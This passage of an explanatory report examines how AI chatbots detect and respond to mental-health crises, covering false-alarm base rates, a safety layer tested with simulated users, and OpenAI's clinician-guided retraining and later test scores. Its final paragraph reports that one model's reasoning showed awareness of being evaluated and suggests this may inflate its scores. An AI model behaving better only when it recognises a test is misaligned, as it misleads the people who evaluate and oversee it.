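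Average recall gives every label equal weight, however rare it is. The two larger models became more accurate overall but, averaged across labels, they missed a larger share of the posts that deserved each one. Byun and colleagues suggest that the models assigned labels less readily after training and had too few examples of the rarer crises. This is a poor trade for a safety detector, because a missed crisis can do more harm than an unnecessary check. All three models remained behind GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which matched the clinicians on about 82% of posts.

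The labelling rules could also teach a detector to overlook hints. Annotators left an ambiguous post unlabelled unless it contained clear signs of a crisis. This rule makes the labels more consistent, but the message about the rehomed cat, the paid rent and the letter would probably count as "no crisis".

### Why a good detector can raise mostly false alarms

CRADLE Bench can't show how often a detector would be wrong in everyday use, since 69% of its test posts describe a crisis. Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of safe cases that a detector correctly leaves alone. If *s* is the sensitivity, *c* the specificity and *p* the share of cases that are crises, the share of alarms that are correct is

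*sp* / [*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)].

For a detector with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity, 100,000 cases would give these results:

| Share of cases that are crises | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47,500 | 500 | 99% |
| 5% | 4,750 | 950 | 83% |
| 0.15% | about 143 | about 999 | 12% |

The last row uses OpenAI's estimate of the share of weekly users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Every row assumes the same detector. Catching every crisis would raise the share of correct alarms in the last row only from 12% to 13%. For half the alarms to be correct, specificity would have to rise from 99% to about 99.86%, and a test with a few hundred safe examples is far too small to establish that.

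How much this matters depends on what an alarm triggers. Seven false alarms for every correct one may be acceptable if the chatbot responds with a gentle question, but if it messages a relative, it will frighten seven families unnecessarily for each one that needed to know.

One remedy is to check each alarm again before acting on it. If a second program rejected 90% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the real ones, about 135 real alarms and 100 false ones would remain in the last row, so 58% would be real. The second program has to make different mistakes from the first, or it will keep the same false alarms.

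### A safety layer instead of retraining

Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, tested a system with a second check of this kind. Most of them work for Sword Health, a digital health company. Their safety layer is separate from the chatbot and does not change how it was trained.

A small detector reads the conversation after every user message. If it flags a risk of self-harm or harm to others, GPT-5-chat decides whether the danger is current or whether the user was, for example, exaggerating or describing the past. If GPT-5-chat confirms the risk, the layer gives the chatbot written instructions for its next reply, such as acknowledging the person's feelings, clarifying anything ambiguous and escalating in proportion to the danger. ASTRA also reads whole conversations, but it reports on them without changing the replies.

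The researchers created 200 simulated users from CRADLE Bench posts. Each talked to GPT-5-chat and to Qwen 3.5 27B, the model used for PsychoSafe, once with the layer on and once with it off. The two versions of a conversation were identical until the layer first confirmed a risk. This produced 800 conversations, of which 662 remained after the researchers removed duplicates and two failures.

Five licensed psychologists, who didn't know the study was comparing two conditions, judged which conversations contained risk and how well the chatbot escalated in those conversations. The table gives the estimated probability of each outcome.

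| Escalation | Qwen, layer off | Qwen, layer on | GPT-5-chat, layer off | GPT-5-chat, layer on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper | 28.3% | 87.5% | 62.9% | 88.5% |
| Too weak | 63.9% | 4.3% | 31.5% | 6.2% |
| Too strong | 6.5% | 8.1% | 3.9% | 5.2% |
| None | 1.3% | 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.1% |

This is better evidence about escalation than either training experiment provides, because the same model had the same conversation until the instructions arrived. The benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 39 to 74 percentage points for Qwen and from 7 to 50 for GPT-5-chat. The psychologists also agreed only moderately on what counted as proper escalation.

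As with PsychoSafe, the improvement came from giving a model instructions at the right moment. A developer can revise such instructions in an afternoon, whereas fine-tuning has to be repeated for each new model. But the chatbot gets no instructions when the detector misses the risk. The layer missed 8% of the risky conversations, and in another 21% it reacted at least two turns after the psychologists would have.

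It also raised a false alarm in 15% of the safe conversations. At that rate, if 0.15% of cases were crises, fewer than one alarm in 100 would be correct. That is probably too pessimistic, because the safe conversations were also based on posts from mental health and crisis forums, and most people's chats are not about those subjects. On a more general set of single prompts, the detector and second check together wrongly flagged about 2% of safe messages and caught 88% of messages about self-harm. At those rates, about 6% of alarms would be correct.

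Areias and colleagues had the psychologists rate escalation only in conversations that contained risk, so the study doesn't show how the chatbots treated safe users after a false alarm. The instruction to clarify ambiguous remarks might limit the effect of a false alarm to one unnecessary question. But some users may have received a full crisis response they didn't need, as happened with the fine-tuned PsychoSafe model.

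## How OpenAI retrained ChatGPT with clinicians' guidance

Unlike most research groups that fine-tune open-weight models, OpenAI sees how its model answers millions of people. On 3 October 2025 it updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5 Instant, to respond better to people in distress, and on 27 October it published results from tests and real use. OpenAI reports that undesired replies became 65–80% less common and attributes this to work with more than 170 clinicians. The improvement is probably real, but nobody outside the company can tell how much of it came from the clinicians.

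### What the clinicians did

The clinicians were psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners from OpenAI's Global Physician Network, a pool of nearly 300. Each did at least one of four jobs: writing ideal replies to mental health prompts, analysing the model's replies, rating the safety of replies from different models, and advising on the general approach. The number who wrote replies could therefore be far below 170. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* describes all 170 as reviewing the model's replies, but OpenAI credits that review to psychiatrists and psychologists.

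OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe sensitive conversations and what the model should and shouldn't do in them. The guides cover psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI reviews them with outside experts, then uses them to train and evaluate the model. It also revised its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, adding that they should pay closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk.

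The announcement includes two sample replies, one to a user who prefers talking to AI and one to a user with delusions, but none to a user considering suicide. In the first, ChatGPT says it is there to add to what other people offer, then asks what makes talking to it feel easier or better. Platformer objects that this question invites a dependent user to compliment the chatbot. A therapist might defend the question as a way to learn what is missing from the user's relationships.

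### What OpenAI has not disclosed

OpenAI says it gave the model further training, but it doesn't say how many replies the clinicians wrote or how many of the training conversations were synthetic. It also doesn't say whether the model learned to imitate the clinicians' replies or a scoring program used them as a standard.

It is also unclear whether the training data included real crisis messages. OpenAI used real conversations to find out where risks arise, and bases some of its tests on difficult examples from real use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card (a developer's report on a model's safety tests), lists information from users among the sources of training data and describes filters that reduce personal details. But this description covers all of a later model's training, so it doesn't show what went into the October update. Another developer could use these documents to copy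 the general method, but not to recreate the dataset.

### Three measurements, three sets of percentages

OpenAI measured the update in live traffic, on more than 1,000 hard test conversations in each area, and with clinicians' ratings of replies. The fourth column below converts the automated scores into a fall in undesired replies so readers can compare them with the other results.

| Area | Live traffic: fall in undesired replies | Automated test: acceptable replies, August to October | Automated test: fall in undesired replies | Clinicians: fall compared with GPT-4o |
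|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 65% | 27% to 92% | 89% | 39% (677 replies) |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% to 91% | 61% | 52% (630 replies) |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 50% to 97% | 94% | 42% (507 replies) |

The live figures come from everyday use, where extreme cases are rare. OpenAI doesn't publish the underlying rates, so a 65% fall could mean that undesired replies dropped from 20% of these conversations to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%.

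The automated tests are deliberately much harder. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), they are typically very long conversations that already contain bad replies from earlier models. OpenAI built them around cases where its existing models did poorly. This favours any new model, because even one that was no better overall would score higher if it failed on different cases.

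The clinicians also judged challenging conversations, but they compared the updated model with GPT-4o, which is older than the August version of GPT-5. They should therefore have found a larger improvement. OpenAI had reported in August that GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. A further 65% reduction would bring the total to about 74% (1 − 0.75 × 0.35), but the clinicians found a 39% reduction for psychosis and mania. The conversations were different, so the numbers need not match exactly, but the clinicians seem to have seen a smaller improvement than OpenAI's own measurements suggest.

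Disagreement among the clinicians, who gave the same verdict 71–77% of the time, could explain some of the gap. If each clinician independently misjudged 15% of replies, two of them would agree about 75% of the time. If undesired replies fell from 40% to 10%, a 75% reduction, these clinicians would record a fall from 43% to 22%, a 49% reduction. But this calculation assumes that each reply has a correct verdict. If clinicians disagree because they have different ideas of good care, their lower figures are as valid as OpenAI's higher ones.

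### What counts as an acceptable reply

The automated scores for psychosis and mania and for emotional reliance almost exactly match those in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on the same day. There, an LLM judge checks only whether a reply contains anything OpenAI's policy disallows. If the tests are the same, as seems likely, "92% compliant" means 92% of replies avoided disallowed content, though they may not have done everything a clinician would want. DistressBench found a wide gap between avoiding harm and offering practical help.

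The self-harm results are also less stable than the announcement suggests. The October card has two self-harm tests, labelled "intent" and "instructions". On the "intent" test, the score rose from 0.874 to 0.933 with the update, but sixteen days later OpenAI published new results for the same two versions, and both scored 0.893. On the "instructions" test, the improvement remained, with a rise from 0.858 to 0.943.

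### Whether the clinicians made the difference

Around the time of the retraining, OpenAI also expanded access to crisis hotlines, redirected sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, and added reminders to take breaks during long sessions. It attributes the 65% fall in undesired replies about self-harm to "additional safeguards and the improved model". The automated tests and the clinicians' ratings are better evidence about the training because they compare what the models wrote.

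But OpenAI set the standard it measured against, as it does with MentalHealthBench. The clinicians who rated the replies also came from the same network as those who helped shape them. OpenAI calls these raters independent but doesn't say whether they knew which model had written each reply.

As with Therabot, no published experiment compares the same model trained with and without the clinicians' material. In the PsychoSafe experiment, written instructions alone raised an open model's score by 20 points, so a clear definition of good behaviour might have produced much of ChatGPT's improvement too. The clinicians advised on OpenAI's definitions, so their guidance could have mattered even if the replies they wrote contributed little.

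There is still good evidence that the retraining worked. All three measurements improved in all three areas, even though they had different judges, conversations and starting points. The gains were also concentrated in the areas OpenAI had targeted. In the October card, the score for psychosis and mania rose by 65 percentage points in seven weeks, while the score for threatening harassment rose by five points and the extremism score fell slightly. A general improvement in the model would have been unlikely to produce that pattern, although the new tests probably exaggerate it because they focus on recent failures.

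OpenAI's November results also support this. GPT-5 Instant, which was updated in October, scored 0.944 for psychosis and mania, while GPT-5 Thinking, which reasons at length before it answers, scored only 0.466. More reasoning evidently did not substitute for training on this behaviour.

ChatGPT's responses to self-harm improved less on the automated test, perhaps because OpenAI had been training its models on the subject since early 2023 and the August version already scored 77%. Transluce's independent comparison also found that newer models from several companies handled crises better. This makes a real improvement at OpenAI more believable, but because other companies' models improved too, it doesn't show that these particular clinicians were necessary.

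### Risk that emerges over several conversations

The October update mostly concerned single conversations. OpenAI reported that its latest models remained over 95% reliable in long conversations it had chosen as likely to cause failures. But a person can reveal their situation across several conversations. The user with the cat might mention on Monday that the cat has a new home and the rent is paid, then open a new chat on Thursday and ask only for help with a letter to their sister.

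In May 2026 OpenAI announced safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk that ChatGPT can use in a later conversation. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. Psychiatrists and psychologists from its network advised on when to create a note, how much earlier context to include in it and how long to use the note. OpenAI also trained the model to recognise warning signs that build up gradually.

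| Test setting | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% improvement | 16% improvement |
| Several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% improvement | 52% improvement |

These figures show how much more often the model gave the intended safe reply in difficult internal tests. The clinicians' results from October also ranged from 39% to 52%, but they measured the drop in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o.

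OpenAI gives no starting scores for the May tests, but a success rate can't exceed 100%, so one that rose by 39% must have started at 72% or lower. Before the update, the model therefore failed at least 28% of the suicide and self-harm tests that spanned several conversations. By the same reasoning, it failed at least a third of those set in one long conversation. This long-conversation test must be different from the one on which OpenAI had reported over 95% reliability in October, and was presumably harder.

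Other evidence confirms that gradual risk was a weak point. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), published two days before OpenAI's announcement, describes how Mpathic, a Seattle company that worked with clinicians, tested six major models. The leading chatbots mostly avoided dangerous answers to prompts about suicide but struggled when risk was subtle or emerged over a long conversation.

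The notes can be wrong. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistaken note could make ChatGPT treat an innocent request as a warning sign. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes in everyday chats, but too few users would have mistaken notes to affect that result much.

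### Later models

OpenAI now also tests its models with simulated users who try to draw out bad replies, and a judge checks every model message instead of only the last. The scores below, from OpenAI's August 2026 card, are the share of messages in self-harm conversations that stayed within policy.

| Model | Messages within policy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 83.9% |
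| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 90.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 91.1% |

When GPT-5.6 Sol replaced the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, the share of messages that broke policy rose from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI calls this a statistically significant regression, but says it saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the new model with real users. That is limited reassurance, since OpenAI had warned for GPT-5.1 that such trials have wide error bars because bad replies in sensitive situations are so rare.

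Scores from different cards are not comparable. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 91.1% on self-harm in the results OpenAI published at its launch, but 81.6% in the August card. OpenAI says its tests, judges and policies all change over time. GPT-5.6 Sol's 90.1% in the August card is 8.5 points higher than GPT-5.3 Instant's score in the same card, but one point lower than GPT-5.3 Instant's launch score.

OpenAI also runs the tests without the system-level safeguards that users have, so the scores can't reflect any benefit from them. One of these safeguards combines safety signals from separate conversations.

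OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol with simulated users in all three areas. Astra also improved significantly in conversations where no single message revealed the danger. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna showed no significant change from their predecessors with simulated users, so people using them may not have the same protection.

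Astra was also less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests or add needless warnings, so it seems to have avoided the overreaction seen in the fine-tuned PsychoSafe model. OpenAI says it taught Astra with worked examples, including some on how to respond to signs of mental health problems, but its description of this training doesn't identify who wrote them.

Some of Astra's improvement could come from recognising when it is being tested. When OpenAI replayed internal coding tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 8.8% of cases, compared with 2.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Coding tasks are very different from crisis conversations, but an adversarial simulated user may be easier to recognise as a test than a copy of an engineer's real work.
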